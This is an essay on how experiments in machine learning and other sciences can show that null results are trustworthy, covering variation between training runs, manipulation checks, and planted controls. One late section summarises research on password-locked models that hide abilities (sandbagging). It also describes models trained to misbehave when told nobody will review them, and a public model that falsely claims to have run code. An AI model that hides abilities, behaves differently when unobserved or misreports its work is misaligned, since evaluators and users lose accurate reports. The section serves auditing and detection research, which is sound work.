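Differences between training runs can cause more error than the choice of test questions. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order in which it sees the data, so two runs of the same method produce models with different accuracies. If an experiment compares two methods using one model from each, asking more questions measures the difference between those models more precisely but doesn't show how much of it comes from the methods.

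Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing data and recipes for training models to reason in Greek, mostly with one run of each. Then they trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

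The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. If method B varied as much, and the researcher trained one model with each method, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, even with unlimited questions. A test that accounted for this variation would have about 13% power to detect a five-point gain, almost the same as the comparison with 100 questions.

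She would probably not run a proper test, because a single run per method gives her no way to see the variation. If she uses 1,670 questions per model and the ordinary formula, she will find a significant difference, in one direction or the other, about 63% of the time even when B is useless. Her null results also become much weaker evidence. Starting from even odds, a null result would leave a 42% chance that B adds five points, but she would believe the chance was below 10%.

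The remedy is to train several models with each method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of runs per method as

r = 2 × [(1.96 + z) × σ/δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 4.4 and δ = 5, 90% power takes about 17 runs per method. For their own effects of 6.3 and 3.2 points, they would have needed about 11 and 40, and they could afford neither.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the researcher might need anywhere from 5 to 645 runs per method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos add that their results look more like an occasional failed run than steady variation, and the formula does not describe occasional failures well.

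*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) has far more data, from 43 models that differed only in the random seed of their initial training. Each model was trained further with ten different seeds, for 430 runs in total. The standard deviation was 0.036 between the initial models and 0.021 between further training runs that started from the same model. If B is a method of further training and its scores have that same standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, four or five runs per method would be enough. But a study that starts every run from the same initial model shows only whether B works on that model.

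Training variation does not always matter this much. Wang compared models trained with different seeds and found more significant differences than chance variation in the questions would produce on one test, but fewer on another. Training variation matters when the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about a method, as she does with B, but not when she only wants to choose between two finished models.

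*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) shows how to report a small number of runs. It trained three versions of an image-recognition system with three seeds each. The average accuracies were almost identical, at 85.2%, 85.3% and 85.1%, but the widest 95% interval for a difference between two versions ran from −1.8 to 1.7 points. The paper says it has not established equivalent performance. That is right if a one-point difference matters, although these runs would be enough to rule out a five-point difference.

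A researcher who can't do enough runs can test the method on smaller models, pool her runs with someone else's, or report that the question is unresolved. She can also measure an outcome that varies less. In the Greek project, the typical length of the models' written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. But a precise result about length doesn't show whether B improves accuracy.

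### A precise result from a broken experiment

These calculations assume that the experiment worked. Lakens warns that an equivalence test cannot show whether the researcher ran the study competently, and sees this as a basic difference between demonstrating an effect and demonstrating its absence. Pairing can make this problem worse. If the script loads the old model twice, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the measured difference and its standard error are both zero, so the study passes an equivalence test with any bounds.

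## How can a study show that its treatment and its measure worked?

A null result is evidence against method B only if the researcher really compared B with the old method, on questions where B could have raised the score. Suppose again that B is meant to raise accuracy by making the model write longer reasoning. The researcher needs to check that B's training code ran, that the model's reasoning became longer, and that the test left room for a higher score.

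Psychologists use a test of intervention fidelity to show whether participants received the treatment as planned. A manipulation check shows whether the treatment changed the state it was meant to change, such as anxiety. The spread of scores shows whether there are floor or ceiling effects. Henderson and Chambers (2022), in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, use "manipulation checks" and "tests of intervention fidelity" interchangeably, but the two can give different results because people can receive a treatment that has no effect on them.

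### Delivery, effect and room to move

In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a Registered Report replication, participants read about an animal's future and rated its mental abilities. They then had to say whether the animal would go to another paddock, live in a forest or become meat. Nine people got this wrong at least once. The question tested fidelity by showing who had taken in the scenario.

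Researchers often skip manipulation checks. Some studies of racket sports tell players what to focus on, such as the ball or their own arm. *Attentional focus strategies in racket sports*, a review, found only two studies that mentioned checking whether players followed these instructions, and one of those didn't report the results of the check.

Fidelity also means keeping the treatment away from people who should not get it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) tested reminder videos that an app showed to some of its users after 1 a.m. Users in the treatment group received more of the videos, and those who never opened the app at night showed no significant change in how much they used it. A researcher testing method B should also confirm that the program did not run B's code when it trained the other model.

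In a well-known experiment from the 1950s, the psychologist Stanley Schachter tested whether anxiety makes people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white coat told participants that they would receive electric shocks. As a manipulation check, participants rated their anxiety before saying whether they would rather wait alone or with others. In some follow-up experiments, the threat did not raise anxiety overall, so a null result from those experiments would be weak evidence about what anxiety does.

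It could still be evidence about the threat. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) tested ways to make people more willing to donate data to AI projects. A dashboard for managing consent made people feel more in control, but a label describing the data did not detectably make the project seem more transparent. If the label also failed to increase donations, that would be evidence against using the label, but not against transparency. Similarly, if the program ran method B's code correctly and the reasoning stayed short, a null result can still show that B doesn't work, but not that longer reasoning fails to help.

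Suppose a psychologist tests whether a nap improves memory by asking people to remember five common words. Almost everyone will remember all five, with or without a nap, which is a ceiling effect. If she instead reads out two hundred unrelated words once, most people will remember so few that she may have a floor effect. A small pilot study would help her choose a suitable list.

### The dispute over manipulation checks

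Asking people about a treatment can change how they respond to it, as Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (2018). They cite a study in which making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life, but only if nobody first asked them to describe their feelings. Describing their feelings apparently led people to attribute their sadness to its cause rather than to their lives in general.

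Their best-known example is a 1988 study in which people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips. A large replication found no effect. But the replication added a video camera, and participants were told that researchers would use the recording to check that they held the pen correctly. When another team ran the experiment with and without a camera, the effect appeared only without it. However, the difference in the effect between the two versions was not statistically significant, so the camera may not explain the failed replication.

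Hauser and colleagues found manipulation checks in a third of 614 articles from psychology journals. In 88% of those, researchers asked participants directly and always at the same point in the experiment, so the researchers could not tell whether the question had affected the result. Hauser and colleagues recommend testing the treatment in a pilot study first, or using measurements that participants don't notice. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* moved its checks into separate pilot tests after the checks made the main questionnaire too tiring.

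Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, agree that clumsy checks can interfere, but disagree that researchers may be better off with no checks at all. A test of whether anxiety makes people seek company assumes that the treatment made them anxious. If a replication fails and nobody checked whether people became anxious, the theory may be wrong or the treatment may have done nothing. *Standards for Experimental Research* (2021) makes a similar case for political science, calling it highly unrealistic to assume that treatments consistently work.

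The two sides disagree less than it seems. Fiedler and colleagues also accept pilot studies and unobtrusive measurements, and they don't want a check in every experiment. They worry more about the quality of the checks. Half of the 143 experiments they reviewed had some kind of check, but some of these tested only whether participants had read the instructions. Very few tried to rule out side effects, such as a sad film also making people angry.

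*Making inferential leaps* (2022) rejects manipulation checks, arguing that they do not improve causal explanations and may lead to weaker tests. This objection is strongest when a study finds an effect, because a passed check does not show that the intended state caused the effect. It is weaker after a null result, when the researcher mainly needs to know whether the treatment did anything.

Many studies can't show that their treatment and measure worked. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* examined 348 treatments and found that about two fifths had no support beyond seeming reasonable. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgment, took 51 of its effect sizes from studies that didn't check whether the treatment worked and 58 from studies that did. The check was successful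 for 56 of those 58. Perhaps the treatments nearly always worked, but researchers may also leave out checks that fail.

#### Dropping participants who fail

Removing participants who fail a manipulation check can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that Schachter's threat changes nobody's anxiety or wish for company. Half of the people in each group are nervous by nature and rate their wish for company at 6 out of 10. The other half are calm and rate it at 4, so the threatened and unthreatened groups both average 5. If the researcher drops the threatened people who don't feel anxious and the unthreatened people who do, she ends up comparing nervous people with calm people and finds a gap of two points. This false effect appears even though the failure rate was the same in both groups.

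The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose method B is useless, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. Suppose also that the half of B's runs in which the training loss (the model's error on its training data) fell least are the least accurate half. If the researcher drops them, the remaining runs will score about 1.7 points too high on average. She should keep every run in the main analysis unless a rule she wrote beforehand says otherwise. The *Criteria for Registered Reports* of the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* (JEPS) similarly require authors to explain in advance what they will do with observations that do not "pass".

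Manipulation checks can also misclassify participants. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. If people who understood the tips have a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and their errors are independent, requiring three correct answers will wrongly exclude about 14% of them.

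A common correction keeps everyone in the analysis and divides the average effect by the share who passed, here 0.66. This assumes that the tips did nothing for people who failed, but someone can miss a question and still use some of the advice. Nakamura and Imai show that researchers can estimate the checks' error rates from the pattern of answers to three checks if their errors are independent. In this experiment, their method gave a larger effect than the average for everyone who received the tips, but a smaller one than the common correction gave.

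Knowing how well a treatment worked can help defend a null result. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* looks at a large replication on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Critics questioned the replication's null result because the treatment was only partly effective, but an analysis that accounted for this still supported the result.

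### The same checks in machine learning

Comparing a language model's files does not change how the model behaves, so most of Hauser and colleagues' objections do not apply. But some checks can still alter an experiment. Gwardys (2026) points out in *torchtest2* that an older testing tool trains the model for one step to see whether its weights change, then leaves it in the changed state. His replacement restores the weights and the random number generators after each check.

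The researcher can confirm that the treatment was delivered by having method B's code write a line to the log each time it runs. A "method B selected" message is weaker evidence, because the program could print it and then train the old way. She should also confirm that training changed the model, since a program can calculate updates and fail to apply them.

While testing training software at Amazon, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Plumbline*) found a program that lost most of its weight updates to rounding. The program stored weights in a compact number format called bf16. Near 0.02, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, but the learning rate was 0.000005, so a typical update was far too small to reach the next number and the program rounded the weight back to its old value. In a given step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not, yet the training loss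 looked normal. Checking only whether any weights changed would miss the problem, because 8% did, so the researcher needs to count how many changed.

The training loss is a poor check by itself. In another case, the software loaded a model with some of its weight matrices transposed. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions did not reveal the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training and the run passed the tests for stable training. Comparing the starting loss with the expected value would have revealed the error immediately. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of which caused no visible failure, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that passed the stability tests.

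#### Removing a component

Researchers often run ablations, in which they remove part of a system to see what it contributes. If the score stays the same, the part may be useless, or the ablation may have failed to remove it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that an ablation can also remove something other than its target. The paper erased directions inside language models that seemed to represent particular concepts. Erasing a direction should have hurt predictions about its concept more than other predictions, but in one layer of one model, the opposite happened in 93% of 99 cases. The paper did not use that layer to judge whether its main test could detect real effects, because a failure to detect anything there would mean little.

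#### Reproducing the baseline

If others have reported that the old model scores 70%, the researcher should get about the same score before she tests B. A score of 64% on 1,700 questions would be too low to be due to chance, so something must differ, such as the wording of the questions or the marking script. A baseline that is too weak often makes B look better than it is.

It can also hide a difference. *SlowLab* (2026), which tests AI agents on a year of experiments that they can't undo, compared language models with a conventional baseline method. The baseline's software was written to read its settings in one order but received them in alphabetical order, so it misread them without producing an error. Correcting this raised the baseline's average result from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. All three differences in one experiment then became significant, and previously significant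 losses in another disappeared.

A check helps only if someone acts on a failure. In a case from *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent had to reproduce baselines before testing its own method. The baselines failed a required check, and after many more experiments the agent settled for documenting the failure. That was honest, but the comparison still had no reliable baseline.

#### Room for a higher score

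A test can leave little room for improvement even when the old model averages 70%, well above guessing and well below a perfect score. Suppose the old model always answers 65% of the questions correctly, the marking key has the wrong answer for another 25%, and the model gets the remaining 10% right half the time. Method B would then have to answer every one of those remaining questions correctly to gain five points. The researcher can check for this problem by asking each question several times and reading some of the answers that the script always rejects.

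### When the program ignores a setting

Suppose the researcher writes "training_method = B" in a settings file, but the program reads a setting called "method". It ignores unknown names and uses its default, the old method. Both models then receive the same training, so there is no true difference to find, even if B would have added five points.

If both runs start from the same random seed and the computer repeats calculations exactly, the two models will be identical. With different seeds they will differ slightly, and so will their scores. The result then looks like an ordinary null result, and some obvious checks pass:

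| Check | Setting works | Setting ignored, same seed | Setting ignored, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings file names B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The training loss falls | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The two finished models differ | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B's own code records that it ran | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A short, outcome-neutral trial is another good check. The researcher trains both ways from the same starting weights, with the same data and seed. If the weights are still identical after a step in which B should have acted, the program has ignored the setting. Some hardware gives slightly different results each time, so she should first run the old method twice to see how much variation to expect.

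Even a modest risk of this fault weakens the evidence. If the odds that B adds five points start out even and the study has 90% power, a null result lowers the chance that B adds five points to just under 10%. If there is also a 10% chance that the program ignored the setting, that figure is about 16%. A reliable check would bring it back down. Better still, the program could stop when it meets a setting it does not recognise. Wen and colleagues similarly require training software to reject settings it does not support.

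General-purpose checks catch only some faults of this kind. Gwardys tested his tool on 191 models of types that were new to it, and it caught 78% of the bugs he had planted, such as a learning rate of zero or inputs that the model ignored. But other researchers had reproduced 28 real bugs from a programming forum, and a tool that tests a model before training could detect only three of them.

### What a passed check leaves open

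A treatment can work but have an undetectable effect by the time the researcher measures the outcome. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small language models, and in 24 of them replaced one of the 256 pieces of text in a single training step. Models with the same seed were identical up to that step, so any later difference between them came from the replacement. Two of the replacements contained a passage of readable prose. Fifty steps later, models that had seen either passage predicted it better than models that had not, with all eight seeds. At the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, Speck and Shepard could not detect the advantage.

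They measured most of the other outcomes only in the finished models, and they say that their null results are not evidence that one example does nothing. They also report the smallest effect each test could have detected. For one passage, the early advantage was 0.044 on their scale of prediction error, but the final test could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, so it could have missed the advantage even if none of it had faded.

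The measurement can also fail for only one method. Suppose B works, and the model reasons at greater length and would answer 75% of the questions correctly. The test cuts off any answer over a length limit, and 7% of B's answers reach the limit before they give a result. B then scores 0.93 × 75%, or about 70%, the same as the old model, whose shorter answers all fit. B's code ran, the reasoning became longer, the baseline reached its published score and the test had room for improvement, so those checks would miss the fault. To find it, the researcher would have to read B's answers or run a positive control with answers as long as B's.

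## How can a study show that it could have found an effect?

A positive control uses the main study's procedure to test for an effect that is already known to exist. To find the length limit that hid method B's gain, the researcher could test another model that reasons at the same length and is known to beat the old model when it has room to finish. The limit would cut off this model's answers too, so its advantage would disappear and the researcher would know that something was wrong with the procedure.

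PCI Registered Reports' favourite example, the search for life on Earth, came about by accident. NASA had planned to send the Galileo spacecraft straight to Jupiter, but after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the agency chose a slower route that passed Venus and Earth to gain speed. Scientific American's *How Would We Know There's Life on Earth?* (2023) recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded NASA to point the instruments at Earth when Galileo passed 960 km above it in December 1990. His team agreed to accept life as an explanation only if all others failed. The instruments detected oxygen, methane in proportions that suggested living things were producing it, the sharp change in reflected infrared light caused by plants, and radio signals that looked engineered.

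Galileo's cameras did worse, showing no sign of civilization in their high-resolution pictures of Australia and Antarctica. Similar pictures of another planet that showed nothing would therefore have been very weak evidence that nobody lived there. Life also covers much of the Earth, so detecting it here does not show that Galileo could have detected a few microbes under the ice of a distant moon.

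Karl Ziemelis, who handled the paper at the journal *Nature*, remembers it as one of the hardest to get accepted, because it did not obviously describe anything new. Most positive controls have the same problem. They confirm what researchers already know, so a researcher who needs discoveries has little reason to spend time on them.

### Known treatments and planted effects

The researcher testing method B could include a treatment that already works, as in a three-arm drug trial, perhaps by training a model with an established method that adds about five points. Alternatively, she could plant an effect by copying the old model's answers and replacing one in six of the wrong answers with correct ones, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. She would then mark and compare the two sets of answers as usual.

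The established method tests every step from the settings file to the significance test, while a planted effect tests only the steps after the point of insertion. The table shows which faults each of three possible controls would reveal if it used the same scripts as the main comparison.

| Fault | Established training method | Model already known to be better | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
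| The program ignores the training setting | Revealed | Missed | Missed |
| The script always loads the old model | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |
| The marking script uses the wrong answer key | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| B's own code contains a bug | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of these controls runs B's code, so she still needs the manipulation checks.

The researcher knows the size of a planted effect exactly, whereas published estimates of the established method's effect may be too high. She can also repeat a planted effect hundreds of times with very little computation, while each repeat of the established method takes another training run. It therefore makes sense to use the established method a few times to show that the whole chain works, and planted effects many times to measure how sensitive the later steps are.

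### Planted signals at LIGO

Physicists combine controls similarly at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that change the lengths of the detectors' arms. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of planted signal. In a software injection, researchers add a simulated wave to the data, which is easy to do in large numbers. In a hardware injection, they use a laser to push a mirror in the detector. They use the hardware injections to validate the software ones. The detector responds slightly differently to a hardware injection than to a real gravitational wave, because the wave doesn't exert a force on the mirror as the laser does, but physicists understand this difference well, and it matters only at high frequencies.

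The most famous hardware injection tested the judgment of hundreds of people as well as the software. Before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave, LIGO and its European partner Virgo let a few members plant signals without telling the others how many, if any. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the analysts alerted telescopes, looked for faults in the instruments and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. Members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

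The planted signal also showed that a control can be faulty. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the signal was supposed to represent a black hole and a neutron star merging somewhere else. The injection software used an outdated model of the wave and had a wrong sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the right values. When a study fails a positive control, the researcher should check the control before blaming the study.

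After removing the fake signal, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) reported no detectable waves in the rest of the data (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*). Recovering the fake signal made this null result more credible because it showed that the search could find a merger. But the result still ruled out very little, because the highest merger rates that fitted the data were 100 to 1,000 times the rates astronomers expected.

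Two blind injections in an earlier run exposed other limits. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the search for merging stars missed the first, a short burst, because it was not designed to find bursts. It found the second, a simulated merger, but a data-quality rule vetoed it because earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking one of the detectors. After a closer look, the team thought it would probably have ruled out the earthquakes as the cause and pursued the signal. Rules for excluding bad data can remove real effects, and a researcher may not notice this unless she applies the same rules to her control.

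### Fake weapons at airports

An airport security officer who finds no weapons all day has produced a long run of null results. Real weapons are so rare that an officer who would miss every one could have the same record as an excellent officer. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices them.

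These fake images test only whether officers can spot a weapon on the screen. In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, which can also test bag searches and pat-downs. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at one airport, using about 1.2 million fake images from four years and almost 1,200 covert tests of X-ray screening. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. The fakes are useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real weapons an officer would catch.

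One likely reason is that some of the fake images look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. If officers learn to notice the flaws, their scores will be a poorer measure of how well they detect real weapons.

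The altered answers for method B could be unrealistic in the same way. If the researcher types the correct answers herself in a neat format, the marking script may accept them but still reject a model's correct answers when they are untidy. She could instead use answers from a better model. If that model scores 85%, using its answers for a random third of the questions and the old model's for the rest would give an average accuracy of 75%. The effect is still five points, but every answer now comes from a model.

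### How much is a passed control worth?

The value of a control depends on how often experiments are broken. Suppose there are 8,000 experiments like the one on method B, and that B adds five points in half of them and does nothing in the other half. Suppose 30% of the experiments are broken, and that a broken one finds no significant difference 95% of the time, whether or not B has an effect. The other 70% work and have 90% power. Finally, suppose 95% of working experiments and 5% of broken ones pass the control, and that chance errors in the control are independent of those in the main comparison. The table shows the null results from these experiments.

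| | All null results | Passed the control | Failed the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| B adds five points, experiment works | 280 | 266 | 14 |
| B adds five points, experiment is broken | 1,140 | 57 | 1,083 |
| B does nothing, experiment works | 2,660 | 2,527 | 133 |
| B does nothing, experiment is broken | 1,140 | 57 | 1,083 |
| Share of null results that hide a real gain | 27% | 11% | 47% |

Without a control, 27% of null results are false negatives, nearly three times the figure the researcher would calculate from power alone. Among null results from experiments that pass the control, the figure is 11%. If the experiment fails the control, the chance that B works is still 47%, so she learns almost nothing from the null result.

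More data would be a poor substitute because four out of five hidden gains in the table come from broken experiments. Raising the power of the working experiments from 90% to 99% would only reduce the 27% to 24%.

The 30% share of broken experiments is an illustration, and a control is less useful when faults are rare. If only 5% of experiments were broken, passing the control would reduce the chance of a hidden gain from 13% to 10%. A control is also less useful if it is easy to pass. If 30% of experiments were broken and half of those could pass, passing would reduce the chance of a hidden gain only from 27% to 21%.

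#### The control should be about as large as the effect

Positive controls are often too easy to detect because the best-known effects tend to be large. With 50 questions per model, for example, the researcher would have a 96% chance of detecting a control that raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, but only a 9% chance of detecting B's rise from 70% to 75%.

A control with a large effect can also miss a partial fault in a big study. Suppose each model answers 1,670 questions, but the marking script gives random marks to half of them. The control's 30-point difference shrinks to 15 points, which the study will still detect almost every time. B's five-point gain shrinks to 2.5 points, and the power to detect it falls from 90% to 32%. A control with a five-point effect would lose the same power and usually fail. The control's effect should therefore be about as large as the smallest effect of interest,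 and the control should use as many questions as the main comparison.

Easy controls caused a similar problem at the airport. Over the four years, the average officer's success rate on fake images rose towards 90%, perhaps because officers had improved or had seen the same fakes before. With most scores near the top, it became harder to tell good officers from very good ones. At first, 93 images per officer were enough for 70% of the variance in scores to reflect real differences between officers, but by the end it took 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

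#### One success is not enough

With 90% power, a sound study fails a five-point control one time in ten, and the study with random marks would pass it about a third of the time. A single run therefore doesn't separate the two studies well, but many runs do, and they also estimate the study's sensitivity, the share of such effects that it detects.

Detecting 20 out of 20 planted effects shows, with 95% confidence, only that a study's sensitivity is above 86%. At a sensitivity of 86%, the study would still detect all 20 about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. With one miss in 20, the lower limit drops to 78%. Showing that sensitivity is above 95% would take 59 detections in a row.

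A sound study with 90% power would detect all 20 only 12% of the time, so requiring a perfect record would reject most sound studies. If the researcher requires at least 15 detections instead, about 99% of sound studies will pass and almost none of those with random marks will.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, so each trial needs new questions and a new random choice of answers to alter. If she alters the same answers each time and repeats the same calculation, she will get the same result 20 times and learn nothing after the first. Repetition also doesn't make a control more realistic. Testing officers on more fake images, for example, can't show how often they would find real weapons.

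### Negative controls

A negative control is a test case in which no effect can exist. For method B, the researcher could compare the old model with itself. If the study finds significant differences in much more than 5% of these comparisons, it is producing too many false positives, and its success on a positive control may mean only that it finds differences whether or not they exist.

A negative control can also expose a false null result. Suppose the second model in every comparison gets less time to answer, which lowers its score by five points and exactly cancels B's gain. A positive control with a 30-point effect would still pass, because 25 points would remain. But if the researcher compared the old model with itself as a negative control, the second copy would score five points lower than the first, even though the two are identical.

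LIGO's analysts created a negative control by shifting one detector's data in time by more than a gravitational wave needs to travel between the sites, so any matching signals in the shifted data had to be coincidences. For the fake signal of 2010, many shifts gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data. It contained five coincidences at least as strong as the fake signal, or one in 40,000 years. Because the analysts had searched six categories of signal, they divided this interval by six and reported a rate of about one in 7,000 years.

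All five coincidences involved the planted signal, which happened to match noise at the other site. When Abadie and colleagues left out the seconds around the signal, they found no coincidences as strong. A negative control is hard to interpret if it may still contain the effect.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-generated science, recommends putting negative controls through the whole analysis, including any rules for selecting results. If the researcher searches twenty groups of questions for a significant difference, she should do the same when she compares the old model with itself. If she made only a single planned comparison in that control, it would show a false positive rate of 5%, although her search produces a rate of 64%.

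Some AI agents already use such controls without a human designing them. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can discover new scientific insights, quotes a log from GPT-6 Astra's study of how the brain processes language. The agent confirmed that two audio inputs were identical for the first 25 seconds. The outputs differed by about two fifths of the reference level in the first ten seconds, so the audio could not have caused that difference. The example comes from a list of good practices, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

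### Hidden abilities in language models

An evaluator who concludes that a language model cannot do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon, is reporting a null result. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have failed to bring it out. As a positive control, the evaluator can use a model they know has an ability that ordinary questions do not reveal.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made models with a known hidden ability because they knew of only a few natural examples. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it.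 Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on poor examples recovered less, however many there were. An evaluator who tries only poor examples and sees no improvement should therefore not conclude that the ability is absent.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, first checked that the hidden ability was there. A locked model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant. Training on one correct example then restored the full performance of every locked model. But it also sometimes improved the negative controls, which were models with no hidden ability, so an evaluator who treated any improvement as proof of a hidden ability would misjudge some of them.

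A planted behavior can also show that a standard test is nearly useless. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave when told that nobody would review their answers, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers. They also trained five matching models without the hidden behavior. Ten existing methods for exposing such behavior elicited it about equally often in both groups. An auditor who found nothing with those methods would have had almost no reason to think a model was safe.

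Their own method trains a small part of the model on examples of a behavior and measures how readily the model learns it. The method separated the two groups and also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. The public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the available parameters brought out this behavior 64% as strongly as training all of them. For two comparison behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger the false claims about code, but none that trigger the other two behaviors.

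#### Planted behaviors may be too easy to find

*How to train your model organism* (2026) sets out criteria for models with planted behaviors. Such a model should reliably show the behavior when triggered and otherwise remain about as capable as the original. Kane and colleagues preregistered a similar test and applied it to models from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviors for comparing auditing tools. They used only the seven that showed their behavior clearly enough. This was sensible because a tool can't be tested on a behavior the model doesn't show, but a tool that finds clear behaviors may still miss faint ones.

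Even planted behaviors of equal strength can differ in how easy they are to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted so that all versions showed it about equally often. Tools that look for a quirk inside the model still did much better on some versions than on others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal training than when they added it afterwards. Adding it afterwards is the usual practice, but it is less realistic.

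An auditing tool that finds every quirk planted in the usual way may miss one that arose naturally. To be a fair control, a planted effect should be similar to the effect it stands for in how it arises as well as in size. Otherwise, the researcher should plant it in several ways and report the worst result.

### When no known effect exists

A new research question may have no known effect to use as a control. Suppose no training method has ever raised scores on the question set that the researcher chose for testing method B. She could show that her training program works by using an established method to raise scores on a different set. She could then show that she can detect a five-point gain on the new set by mixing in a better model's answers. These controls cover most steps of the experiment, but neither would reveal a fault that appears only when a newly trained model answers the new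 questions.

In 2010, LIGO's physicists had never detected a gravitational wave, but they could still plant a simulated one because general relativity predicts what the wave from a merger should look like. A planted effect is a good test only if the prediction behind it is good, as the missed burst in the earlier run showed. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration warned that the first real signal might look nothing like the exercise. But Biwer and colleagues note that the first waves LIGO detected came from merging black holes, so the physicists had practised on roughly the right kind of signal.

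The researcher testing method B has no theory as good as general relativity to predict what B will do. If her controls all involve higher accuracy, they can't show whether she would have noticed if B made a model's answers more consistent. After a null result, she can say only that she found no sign of a five-point gain in accuracy and that her study usually detects gains of that size.

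## How can a program check these conditions?

A program can compare a study with its plan only if the plan specifies exactly what the researcher will measure and which results will lead to which conclusion. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) compared the plans and papers for 300 psychology studies. The plans often lacked details of the methods, and researchers frequently departed from their plans without saying so.

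### Hypotheses that a computer can evaluate

*Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable* (Lakens and DeBruine, 2020) proposes writing each prediction in a form that a computer can test. Its example is DeBruine's 2002 study of whether people behave more generously towards those who look like them. Participants played a game for money with partners whose pictures she had blended with either the participant's own face or a stranger's. Participants trusted partners more often when the partners resembled them, but did not return those partners' trust more often. DeBruine concluded that resemblance can increase generous behavior. But she had not stated in advance that one of the two effects would be enough to support her hypothesis, so anyone who repeated the study and found a different pattern would have to guess whether that pattern supported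 it.

The new version is a structured text file. Each criterion consists of an analysis, one of its results, a comparison sign and a number. For example, the lower end of the confidence interval for trust must be above 0, and the upper end must be above 0.2, the smallest effect of interest. The data support the hypothesis if both criteria hold for trust or both hold for returning trust. They count against it if both upper ends are below 0.2, and any other pattern is inconclusive. The intervals were 0.02 to 0.98 for trust and −0.51 to 0.43 for returning trust, so the program reports that the data support the hypothesis. The software can also simulate data before the study and count how often each outcome occurs.

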